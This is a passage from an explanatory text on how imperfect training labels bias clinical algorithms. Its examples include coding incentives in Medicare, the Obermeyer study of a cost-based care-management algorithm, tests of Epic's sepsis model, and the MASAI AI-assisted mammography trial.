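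Claims can also include codes for diseases that patients don't have. In Japanese claims from 2020 and 2021, diagnosis codes alone identified 92.6% of patients hospitalised with COVID-19, according to *Development and Validation of Claims-based Algorithms for Identifying Hospitalized Patients With COVID-19*. But of all the patients identified this way, just 11.0% were true cases, a share known as the positive predictive value (PPV). One likely reason is that doctors code a suspected disease to justify testing for it. Combining diagnosis codes with procedure codes raised the PPV to 70.3% and barely changed the sensitivity. Despite such errors, developers use billing codes as labels even for emergencies such as sepsis.

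### How payment rules change the codes

Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, pays for care in two ways. Under *fee-for-service* Medicare, the government generally pays doctors for each procedure, so they have little financial reason to record every illness. Under *Medicare Advantage*, it pays private insurers a set amount for each member, which is higher for members with more serious diagnoses.

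MedPAC's *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026), a report from the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, gives the example of an 80-year-old man with uncomplicated diabetes. His insurer would have received $8,010 for him in 2022, or $11,630 (45% more) if it had also recorded vascular disease.

Insurers therefore look for diagnoses that doctors have not coded, both by assessing members' health themselves and by searching their medical records. The philanthropic organisation Arnold Ventures (2026) cites a MedPAC finding that these two practices account for about half of the extra coding in Medicare Advantage.

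MedPAC projects that Medicare Advantage members' risk scores in 2026 will be about 10% higher than those of similar people in fee-for-service Medicare. The government reduces the scores by 5.9% to compensate, but they remain about 4% too high, which costs the government $22 billion. In 2024, the gap before the reduction was 14%. It has narrowed mainly because a new payment formula, V28, removed or limited diagnoses that Medicare Advantage insurers coded more aggressively.

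The size of the gap is disputed. MedPAC assumes that people in Medicare Advantage are, on average, as ill as other people on Medicare who match them on age, sex, eligibility for Medicaid (public insurance for people on low incomes) and whether they live in an institution. If Medicare Advantage attracted sicker people within those groups, the method would count real illness as extra coding. A memo from a group that supports Medicare Advantage, *MedPAC* (Buck, 2026), cites an analysis in which leaders of the government's Medicare agency estimated the gap at only 1.5% to 2%.

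Medical measurements support MedPAC on the direction of the effect, but don't confirm its exact size. One study MedPAC cites used medical records and laboratory data, and found that obesity and chronic kidney disease were no more common in Medicare Advantage than in fee-for-service Medicare. Yet in a study of the diagnoses used for payment, obesity appeared 96% more often in Medicare Advantage and moderate kidney disease 56% more often.

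Many of the extra diagnoses may be correct, since fee-for-service doctors don't record some illnesses. But the number of codes depends partly on who pays, which is a problem for developers. A model trained on patients from both programmes could learn that Medicare Advantage members have more kidney disease. A change in the payment formula could also look like a change in the nation's health. In early 2026, the government proposed to stop counting diagnoses that insurers took from record searches without linking them to a visit. Brookings (2026) pointed out that insurers might recapture many of these diagnoses in other ways.

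### A correct total with the wrong patients

Codes can give the right number of cases in a population but identify the wrong people. The share of people who have a code, called the *apparent prevalence*, depends on the true prevalence and on both kinds of error:

apparent prevalence = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)

Suppose 5% of people have a disease, and its code has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 98%:

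0.60 × 0.05 + 0.02 × 0.95 = 0.030 + 0.019 = 0.049

Among 10,000 people, 490 have the code, but only 300 of them have the disease, a PPV of 61%. The other 190 are healthy, and 200 people with the disease have no code. These errors almost cancel out in the total, so the apparent prevalence of 4.9% would look accurate to a researcher who compared it with a good national survey. But a model learns from individual patients' labels, and 390 of those are wrong.

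A researcher who knows the sensitivity and specificity can rearrange the formula to correct a misleading total:

prevalence = (apparent prevalence + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here that gives 0.029 ÷ 0.58, or 5%. The correction doesn't identify which patients are ill. It also fails if the codes' sensitivity differs between groups and the researcher uses one value for everybody. If a second group has the same 5% prevalence but sees doctors less often, so that the code's sensitivity is only 40%, its apparent prevalence will be 3.9%. A model trained on the codes would predict a risk that is a fifth lower for this group.

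Dementia codes are worse than the ones in this example. *Performance of Claims-based Dementia Algorithms* (Wu, Park and colleagues, 2025) compared two sets of rules for finding dementia in claims with a national survey of older people living in the community. The survey classified 8% to 9% of them as having probable dementia. The Bynum Standard, one of the two sets of rules, had a sensitivity of 24% to 36%, depending on the year and the type of Medicare, and a PPV of 62% to 71%. With a sensitivity of 30% and a PPV of 65%, the prevalence calculated from claims would be about 4%, roughly half the survey's figure.

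The other set of rules had a higher sensitivity, between 31% and 49%, but still missed more than half the cases. The survey's classification is not a clinical diagnosis, so some of the disagreement may come from errors in the survey.

In the 2019 survey, the Bynum rules found 36% of cases in fee-for-service Medicare but only 25% in Medicare Advantage. The gap may arise because Medicare Advantage insurers submit incomplete records of their members' care, as MedPAC finds. These insurers report more diagnoses overall, but they have a reason to report the ones that raise their payments.

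### A programme for patients with complex needs

Many American health systems run *care management programmes* for people with several serious illnesses. Patients get extra primary care appointments and dedicated nurses who help to coordinate their care. Places are expensive, so health systems use algorithms to decide who should get them. By industry estimates, such algorithms score about 200 million people a year.

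For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues obtained one such algorithm's scores for patients at a large academic hospital, along with the patients' claims and health records. Outside researchers can rarely examine a commercial algorithm so closely. The paper does not name the product, but *Common healthcare algorithm biased, reduces care for black patients*, in Becker's Hospital Review, identifies the seller as Optum, part of UnitedHealth Group, citing the Wall Street Journal.

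The study covered 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients between 2013 and 2015. All had insurance, 71% through commercial plans and the rest through Medicare. The algorithm used the previous year's claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs, but not race. The hospital automatically identified patients in the top 3% of scores for the programme. It asked primary care doctors to consider enrolling their patients who scored above the 55th percentile.

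The training label was each patient's total medical cost in the following year, used as a proxy for their need for care. This was convenient because insurers record costs precisely and sicker people generally have higher costs.

### Equal scores and unequal illness

Obermeyer and colleagues measured illness by counting each patient's active chronic conditions. At the threshold for automatic identification, Black patients had 26% more of these conditions than white patients, with an average of 4.8 compared with 3.8.

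The count came from diagnosis codes, so it could have reflected differences in coding. The health records allowed a better check because they included test results, which claims leave out. At the same score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia, as well as higher cholesterol. Their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher, and their HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar, was 0.6 percentage points higher. The team calculated from earlier research that this difference in HbA1c implies a 30% difference in the risk of death.

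But the algorithm predicted costs well for both Black and white patients. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, care later cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. A developer who checked only the accuracy of the cost predictions for each race would have found almost nothing wrong.

### Why cost understated need

Care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Some conditions cost more to treat than others, but the gap was still $1,144 when comparing patients with the same specific conditions.

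A simple comparison of average costs would have hidden this. Black patients in the study cost more on average, $8,442 a year compared with $7,540 for white patients, because they were sicker. They had 58% more chronic conditions but cost only 12% more.

Suppose that cost is proportional to illness, and that a white patient receives $10,000 of care for an illness for which a Black patient receives only $8,000. If the algorithm correctly predicts that a white patient and a Black patient will each cost $10,000, it gives them the same score even though the Black patient is 25% sicker. More accurate cost predictions would not help, because the error comes from using cost as the label for health needs.

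Even insured patients can have trouble getting care because they lack transport, can't leave work or can't find childcare. Obermeyer and colleagues also discuss discrimination, doctors' perceptions of Black patients and Black patients' lower trust in the health system. They cite a trial in which Black patients randomly assigned to Black doctors accepted more of the recommended preventive care than those assigned to white doctors. Black patients also had lower costs for specialists and inpatient surgery but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis, which may mean that some received treatment only once they were seriously ill. The study did not measure how much each cause contributed.

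Leaving race out of the inputs could not solve the problem, because the difference in spending was already in the label. *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021) quotes later guidance in which Obermeyer's team says that bias from algorithms "aimed at the wrong target" is far more common than the other kind they describe. The team adds that with the right label, developers may even want to include race, because it can improve the predictions.

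In *Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data*, Singh and Ramamurthy (2019) found the same bias in care management models they had trained on a nationally representative survey, so it was not limited to one hospital.

### What a correction would change

Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a programme without the gap in illness. They swapped a white patient just above the threshold with a sicker Black patient just below it, and repeated this until the patients on either side were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those automatically identified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

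The 46.5% is the study's best-known result, but it is not a forecast of what a better algorithm would do. The simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which an algorithm has to predict. It also replaced healthier white patients above the threshold only with sicker Black patients below it, never with sicker white patients.

The team also trained three new models on the hospital's data, which give a more realistic estimate. The models differed only in their labels: total cost, *avoidable cost* (from emergency visits and hospital stays) or the number of active chronic conditions. The researchers then examined the top 3% of patients chosen by each model, using patients they had held out of training:

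| Training label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected. The patients selected by the chronic-conditions model accounted for a smaller share of total costs, but almost the same share of avoidable costs (18.2% compared with 18.7%). A hospital that mainly wanted to prevent emergencies would therefore have lost little by changing the label. The model trained on avoidable cost did better on that measure than both other models, and it also selected more Black patients than the total-cost model.

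Doctors had the final say for many patients, so they could have corrected the scores. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random from those with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and the difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.83). If the hospital had used the chronic-conditions model to choose the sickest patients at each score, 26.9% would have been Black. So there is little evidence that the doctors' judgement made up for the wrong label.

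### The test with the developer

After finishing their analysis, the researchers contacted the company that made the algorithm. The company repeated the analysis on its own national data from 3,695,943 commercially insured patients and found the same problem. In total, Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores.

The researchers and the company then changed the label from future cost to an index that combined predictions of health and cost. They kept the same patients, inputs and training method. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

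This is strong evidence that the choice of label caused most of the bias, because little else changed. The size of the improvement is less certain. Some improvement was to be expected, because the new label and the team's test both included a measure of health. The test also examined the scores and did not measure whether patients received better care. The company and the researchers planned to include improvements in a future version, but the paper does not report that hospitals had received one.

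### Was cost a reasonable thing to predict?

The algorithm was trained to predict cost. Coots, Linn and colleagues (2024), in *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, agree that it was well calibrated for cost, meaning that patients of either race with the same score went on to cost about the same, but that it was biased as a measure of need. An insurer could reasonably use the scores to set next year's budget, but they would mislead a hospital choosing whom to help.

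The care programme also aimed to save money. *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (2020) notes that some developers predict high costs because they want to reduce them, and Obermeyer and colleagues call the company's choice reasonable. But nurses cannot prevent some costs, such as those of a planned operation. Such programmes work mainly by preventing sudden deterioration, and they increase some spending, including on primary care. Even a hospital that wanted only to save money would probably do better to predict avoidable costs than total costs.

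Every alternative label has biases too. A count of chronic conditions omits undiagnosed illnesses, so it may still understate the needs of people who rarely see a doctor. Payment rules also affect this count. If a health system used coded conditions to compare patients in traditional Medicare with those in Medicare Advantage, the Medicare Advantage patients could look needier because their insurers had searched harder for diagnoses. Avoidable cost leaves out people who stay at home when they should go to hospital.

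None of these labels measures how much the programme would help someone. A patient with six well-managed conditions might gain less from a nurse's calls than a patient with two badly managed ones. Health systems assume that the people with the greatest needs will benefit most, which is plausible but can't be established from insurance claims alone. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) uses the term *omitted payoffs bias* for cases where the available label only partly reflects what people care about. A hospital could learn more by offering places to some eligible patients at random and comparing their outcomes with those of the rest.

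Every label is imperfect, which is a reason to compare several, as Obermeyer and colleagues did, but does not justify continuing to use total cost. The test results pointed in the same direction as the count of conditions, and they do not depend on how a doctor codes an illness, although they do depend on someone having ordered the test.

If cost is the only label available, using fewer inputs may help. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) compared a simple model with a complex one, both trained to predict cost from the data that Obermeyer's team had released. The simple model found more high-need patients, regardless of how many places the programme had. This is probably because some of the complex model's extra inputs, such as past spending, helped it predict who uses a lot of care rather than who needs it. The released data were synthetic, to protect patients'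 privacy, so the result needs repeating on real records.

### What has changed since 2019

Developers now have better ways to check a label before building a model on it. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, published in September 2025, tested a method called AEquity on three possible labels: total cost, avoidable cost and chronic conditions. AEquity needed only 1,024 patients, half of them Black and half white, to identify the least biased label, so a hospital could run this check before paying for a full model. But the method can only compare recorded labels, and it cannot recover illnesses missing from all of them.

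Medicare's payment formula also predicts spending, so if past spending on a group was too low, the formula can set payments for that group too low. Reitsma, McGuire and Rose (2025), in *Algorithms to Improve Fairness in Medicare Risk Adjustment*, tested two remedies on data from 4.4 million people. *Constrained regression* makes the formula meet a chosen spending target for each group while it is being fitted, and *postprocessing* adjusts the predictions afterwards. Both met the targets for minority racial and ethnic groups without making the payment system less accurate overall. Policymakers would still have to decide what a fair target is, and insurers might not spend the extra money on the patients it was meant for.

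There is less evidence that the commercial tools have changed. Coots and colleagues still describe predicting costs as "a common strategy" for choosing patients for care management, but they cite the 2019 study, so their review is weak evidence of current practice. The newer studies tested research methods, not the products that hospitals buy. A hospital can check its own product by asking the vendor which label it was trained to predict, then comparing the medical test results of Black and white patients with equal scores.

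## A sepsis alarm trained on billing codes

A sepsis alarm has to be right to within hours, so it needs more precisely dated diagnoses than a programme that helps patients over the coming year. Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the patient's own organs. *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now* (Halamka and Cerrato, 2022) reports that more than 1.7 million Americans develop sepsis each year, and that at least 350,000 adults die of it in hospital or leave for a hospice. The Epic Sepsis Model is software that warns hospital staff which patients are likely to develop sepsis. Its developer used billing codes to decide which past patients had had it. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model before anyone published an independent test.

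### How the alarm works and how it spread

Epic Systems sells the electronic record software that more than half of US hospitals and health systems use. It released the sepsis model in 2018 as part of that software. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that the training data came from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015.

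The model is a form of logistic regression, which gives each input a fixed weight and adds up the results. Its inputs include vital signs, laboratory values and medications such as antibiotics. According to MedCity News (2021), it gives each patient a new score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert, and Epic suggested a threshold between 5 and 8.

Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports that 170 of Epic's customers used the model by June 2021. Epic's own documents gave it an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight* quotes researchers who found no published independent validation of the model. Hospitals may also have had a financial reason to adopt Epic's software. The news site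 STAT found that Epic gave incentives to customers who used its algorithms, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic pays hospitals that use its EHR algorithms, report finds*.

Epic denies keeping the model secret. It says that hospital administrators can see the full formula and that customers can read about the model's accuracy and training on a company website. Customers could therefore have checked the model themselves, but outside researchers could not.

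### Why the time of diagnosis matters

A sepsis code on a hospital bill covers the whole stay and doesn't show whether the patient arrived with sepsis or developed it on the sixth day. To train an alarm, Epic needed a start time for the sepsis, and it used the moment when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests.

Karandeep Singh, then a researcher at the University of Michigan, explained in the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that the model learned to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. If doctors missed a case and nobody billed for it, the training data counted that patient as free of sepsis.

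The antibiotic input adds a second problem. An order for antibiotics, like the night-time blood tests described earlier, reveals that a doctor is already worried. Researchers call this *label leakage*. Suppose a patient's afternoon goes like this:

1. At 14:00 she becomes feverish and confused.
2. At 15:00 a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics and a blood culture, which tests for bacteria in the blood.
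3. At 15:15 the model takes the antibiotics into account, and her score crosses the alert threshold.
4. At 18:00 her test results show organ damage, and she meets the formal definition of sepsis.

The alert came 15 minutes after the doctor had acted on suspected sepsis. A researcher who compares the alert with the time the patient met the formal definition will still count it as a warning of nearly three hours.

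Such delays between suspicion and formal onset are common. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* showed 153 clinicians descriptions of eight real cases. On average, the clinicians would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met Sepsis-3, the current international definition. They may have been quicker to act because they were reading about cases of sepsis rather than treating a ward full of patients. Still, an alarm that sounds three or four hours before a patient meets the formal definition may be no faster than a careful doctor.

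### The first independent test

In June 2021, Singh, Andrew Wong and other researchers published a test of the model at Michigan Medicine, the university's health system. They studied about 38,500 hospital stays by more than 27,000 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. They defined sepsis much as Medicare and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) do, by clinical signs, test results and treatment instead of billing codes. By that definition, sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, or about 7%.

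The model's AUC was 0.63. At an alert threshold of six, its sensitivity was 33% and its specificity 83%. It raised alerts in 18% of stays, but only 12% of those stays involved sepsis, so staff would have had to assess about eight patients to find one case.

The study's best-known figure is that the model identified "only 7%" of patients with sepsis whom a clinician had missed. The 7% is 183 patients out of all 2,552 sepsis cases, although the wording suggests a share of the missed cases. The model flagged about 840 patients with sepsis in total, so doctors had already treated roughly 660 of them promptly. It raised alerts in 18% of hospital stays, or about 6,900 stays, which is roughly 38 for each of those 183 patients.

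Whether that is worthwhile depends on how long each alert takes to check and whether staff keep responding. At two minutes per alert, a nurse would spend about an hour and a quarter to find each missed patient, which many hospitals would accept. But if staff start ignoring alerts because seven in eight are false, the hospital may gain nothing.

Epic's figures and Michigan's can both be correct. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition of sepsis and of when it began. The model performed well in a later study by other researchers, which identified sepsis from diagnosis codes, the kind of label the model was trained to predict. Its AUC was 0.83, at the top of Epic's range.

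### Scores from before treatment began

The 2021 test counted scores from before patients met the definition of sepsis, but some of those scores came after a doctor had already ordered tests or treatment. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) excluded these later scores in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. They used 77,582 Michigan hospital stays from 2018 to 2020, of which 3,766 involved sepsis. They took the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that a clinician suspected sepsis (lactate builds up in the blood when organs get too little oxygen). In 84.8% of the sepsis cases, one of these orders came before the patient met the definition of sepsis.

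| Scores included | AUC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the definition | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the first sign of suspicion | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, the model does slightly worse than guessing. About 4.9% of all stays involved sepsis, so an alert with a PPV of 5% gave staff almost no information.

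Label leakage explains only part of the fall, because any model has less information early in a stay. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nurses' assessments, personal details and past visits, but no doctors' orders. Its AUC also fell, by 0.09 (from 0.60 to 0.51), compared with 0.15 for Epic's model. More than half of Epic's drop might therefore have happened without any leakage.

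The scoring method may also have exaggerated the differences. The team represented each stay by its highest score, and a longer stay gives the score more chances to rise. Patients without sepsis typically stayed 86 hours, while half of those with sepsis met the definition within five hours. Cutting off the scores at the first order therefore probably lowered the model's measured performance. Including all scores until discharge raised it, because patients with sepsis typically stayed 268 hours.

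Even with these reservations, the study undermines the case for the original model. A sepsis alarm is useful only if it alerts staff to sepsis they haven't already recognized, and at Michigan this one rarely, if ever, did.

### Epic's reply and the revised model

In response to the 2021 study, Epic said that the researchers had not tuned the model to their hospital, as customers should before using it, and that their threshold suited a team that wanted to check many patients. According to TechTarget, the company regarded the 183 patients as evidence in its favour and said the model could identify sepsis up to four hours before clinicians did.

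A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the model would have missed even more sepsis cases than the 67% it already missed, and its AUC would still have been 0.63.

Epic's argument about differences between hospitals was stronger. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of nine hospitals, which found that the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. Michigan Medicine, a large referral centre, may therefore have been a hard test for the model.

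Epic began work on a new version in February 2021, before the Michigan study appeared, and released it in 2022. The new version uses a large set of decision trees instead of fixed weights, and hospitals can retrain it on their own patients. Its training label is based on the Sepsis-3 definition instead of billing codes. Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that this definition did not exist when it developed the first model. That fits the age of the training data, but experts published Sepsis-3 in 2016, two years before Epic released the first model.

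In August 2025, more than 100 organisations still used the old version, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new one. The sepsis model's average AUC was 0.65 in a 2026 meta-analysis, according to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*. Epic correctly objected that most of the studies had tested its first-generation models, but the result still matters to patients at hospitals that use those models.

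### Tests of the revised model

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems, each of which had first tuned the new version to its own patients. To compare the systems, they set each one's threshold so that sensitivity was 60%:

| Health system | AUC | AUC before clinicians acted | PPV | Sepsis cases excluded |
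|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 0.80 | 13% | 30.1% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 0.82 | 26% | 15.4% |
| Emory, Georgia | 0.90 | 0.89 | 25% | 9.8% |
| MetroHealth, Ohio | 0.92 | 0.90 | 20% | 20.0% |

The new version performed better than the old one at every site, and its AUC fell by no more than 0.03 when the team counted only scores from before clinicians acted. For patients it correctly flagged, the typical warning came between 1.4 and 7.1 hours before a clinician showed any sign of suspecting sepsis.

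The last column makes the 60% sensitivity less impressive. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from a patient's first hour if there is no blood count yet, so the researchers excluded people who developed sepsis during that time. At Michigan, these patients made up 30.1% of sepsis cases. If we count them as missed, sensitivity there would be about 42%.

A single national threshold would also work badly. The threshold that gave 60% sensitivity was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many patients or send its staff too many alerts.

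Doctors' behaviour still affects the label. Under the Sepsis-3 criteria that Wong and colleagues used, a case counts only if someone ordered a culture and gave antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis nobody treated counts as healthy, just as under the billing codes. The alerts were also live during the study, so an alert could have prompted the orders that made it count as correct. The share of patients with sepsis didn't rise after the new version arrived, which suggests this effect was small.

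Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, avoided that problem by running the model silently at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in New England. Nobody treating the patients could see the scores. The team compared the same scores from 198,494 encounters with three definitions of sepsis:

| Definition | Main use | Cases | AUC |
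|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | Medicare quality reports | 2,366 | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | CDC surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 |

The choice of definition changed the number of cases by a factor of 2.5 and the AUC by 0.09, about the same as the AUC difference between the best and worst health systems in the previous study.

The mix of patients mattered even more. About two thirds of the encounters were emergency visits after which the patient went home, and only 0.3% of those met the Sepsis-3 definition of sepsis. A model can easily give most of these patients low scores. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the ones ward staff would receive alerts about, the AUC was 0.75 instead of 0.89.

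Dutta and colleagues also repeated the before-treatment test and concluded that the new version's performance did not fall significantly. That is a little too generous, because the evidence is mixed. The AUC for Sepsis-3 held up when they removed scores from after the first antibiotic or culture order, but it fell to 0.75 when they removed scores from after the first lactate test. A measure that combines sensitivity and PPV rose under the same lactate restriction. The AUC of 0.75 is still far better than the original version's 0.47.

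Staff experience an alarm one alert at a time. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested how much evaluating alerts this way changes the model's measured performance. They ran the new version silently in 31,951 hospitalisations at three hospitals around Boston. When they represented each patient by one high score, the AUC was 0.86, with about six false alerts for every true one. When they instead checked the scores every hour against whether sepsis followed within the next eight hours, the AUC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one.

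Hospitals often silence repeat alerts for some hours to spare their staff. When the team simulated silencing them for eight hours, the AUC fell to 0.53. Tuttle and colleagues think early false alarms often silenced later, useful alerts.

These hospitals had not tuned the model to their own patients. Wong and colleagues studied four sites that had, and found AUCs between 0.75 and 0.86 when they scored individual predictions. The Boston team also calculated the AUC separately for each hour of the stay and averaged the results. That probably lowered it, because a model can't raise its hourly score by predicting more sepsis soon after arrival, when most cases appear. The 0.62 is therefore pessimistic, but the 0.86 overstates the performance nurses would see.

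### Do sepsis alerts save lives?

None of these studies measured whether the new version prevented deaths. Dutta and colleagues found one study of the original version that suggested a benefit. After a hospital introduced the alerts, the odds that a patient with sepsis would die there fell by 44%. But that study's researchers compared patients before and after the change and used billing codes to find those with sepsis.

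A sepsis alarm can change which patients are coded as having sepsis, as well as how they are treated. Suppose a hospital codes 100 patients a year as having sepsis and 20 of them die. With the alarm switched on, doctors also notice and code 50 patients with milder sepsis, two of whom die. The death rate falls from 20% to 14.7%, even though the alarm hasn't prevented any deaths.

A rival system, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), has better evidence. In 2022, Adams and colleagues reported a prospective study in which it monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals. They focused on 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system had flagged before they received antibiotics, which avoids the fault in the original Epic tests. After adjustment for how ill the patients were, the risk of dying in hospital was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three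 hours than when nobody did.

However, the study did not assign patients at random. Clinicians may respond faster to clear-cut cases or on quieter shifts, and those patients might do better anyway. The study is good evidence that prompt responses to alerts are associated with better survival, but weaker evidence that the alerts caused it.

*Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) tested Duke University's Sepsis Watch in the emergency departments of another health system. It did well, with an AUC between 0.91 and 0.96. Emergency departments see many patients who are plainly not septic, so these figures are not directly comparable with results from hospital wards.

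### Models that learn whole medical histories

Newer models predict many illnesses at once from a person's sequence of coded events. They work much like language models, with diagnoses in place of words. They estimate what will enter the record next and when, and can repeat this step to generate a possible future for that person.

*Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (Shmatko et al., 2025) describes Delphi-2M, a model trained on data from about 400,000 UK Biobank participants. It predicts the rates of more than 1,000 diseases and can simulate a person's health for up to 20 years. Its accuracy was similar to that of existing models for single diseases. On data from 1.9 million people in Denmark, the unchanged model had an average AUC of about 0.67, somewhat lower than in Britain.

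This was a demanding external test, but 0.67 is an average over very different diseases and does not show that the predictions are good enough to guide an individual patient's care.

Delphi-2M also learned patterns that came from how its data was collected. UK Biobank's diagnoses come from hospitals, family doctors and the participants themselves, and not everyone has records from every source. Hospitals record nearly all cases of septicaemia, a term for severe bloodstream infection that overlaps with sepsis. The model predicted more septicaemia for people who already had other diagnoses from hospital records. Some of those people were sicker, but others simply had hospital records in the dataset. Shmatko and colleagues also found that recruitment had an effect, because people had to survive to middle age to join the study.

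Epic has built similar models from Cosmos, a database that pools its customers' records after removing patients' identities. *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (Waxler et al.) describes a family of models trained on 115 billion events from 118 million patients, including diagnoses, laboratory results, medications and visits. Across 78 tasks, such as predicting diagnoses, disease course and length of hospital stay, the models generally matched or beat models trained for a single task, and larger versions did better.

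Those tests used records from Cosmos itself, so they were internal validation, even though the database covers hundreds of health systems. The two timing problems of the sepsis alarm also apply to such models. An antibiotic order is an event in the sequence, so a model trained to predict the next event will learn what doctors tend to do as well as how diseases develop. That is useful for planning beds or staff, which depend on what doctors do. To use such a model as a sepsis alarm, a hospital would still have to check how well it predicts sepsis before the first antibiotic order.

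## The MASAI breast screening trial and the steps of testing before release

Unlike any of the studies of sepsis alarms, the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) in Sweden used random assignment. It divided 105,934 women into two groups, and radiologists used AI to help them read the mammograms (breast X-rays) of one group. With AI, they found more cancers and did 44% fewer readings.

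### How AI changed the reading

In European screening programmes, two radiologists usually read each mammogram, because one reader misses more cancers. This takes a great deal of specialists' time, and most of the women are healthy. In *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) describe a way to reserve the second reader for the examinations most likely to need one. Transpara, a program from the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical, gave each examination in the trial's AI group a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. For scores of 8 and above, the program also marked suspicious areas. Radiologists were told to read the images unaided before switching on the marks.

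The radiologists still decided which women to recall for further tests. The program put 7.2% of the AI group in the top category, but the radiologists recalled only 2.1% of the whole AI group. The program flagged 1.2% of examinations as extra high risk, and even then the radiologists recalled only 38.9% of them. The trial therefore tested the software together with the radiologists and the reading rules, and its results do not apply to the software alone.

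The hospital's image archive automatically assigned each woman to a group after the radiographer had taken the pictures, so neither the woman nor the radiographer could influence the assignment. The radiologists knew which group they were reading because they could see the scores. They rolled a die before each session to decide which group to read, which stopped those who favored AI from choosing the AI group. Only 172 of the 106,106 women who came for screening opted out, so the trial included nearly everyone who attended, unlike the cough studies, which relied on volunteers.

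The program's training labels were also better than most described so far. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues report in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* that the developers used more than 200,000 examinations from over ten countries, with more than 10,000 cancers confirmed by biopsy. The developers also marked earlier mammograms on which a cancer was visible but radiologists had missed it. If they had taken their labels from radiologists' reports, they would have labelled those images normal.

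### What the trial found

| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 82 | 93 |

Radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, a 29% increase (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%). The AI group had only seven more false alarms. The 44% fall in workload is in the number of readings, not hours, and a radiologist may spend longer on an examination the program has flagged.

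Screening can find cancers that grow so slowly they would never have caused harm, a problem known as *overdiagnosis*, and women who have them get treatment they did not need. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, and most of these were small and had not reached the lymph nodes. The other 23 were *in situ*, meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue. The groups screened with and without AI each had three cases of the least aggressive grade of the main in situ type. These results suggest that many of the extra cancers were worth finding early, but they cannot rule out some overdiagnosis.

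The trial's main outcome was the number of *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next scheduled screening. These cancers show what screening missed. The researchers counted them by waiting two years and checking the regional cancer registry.

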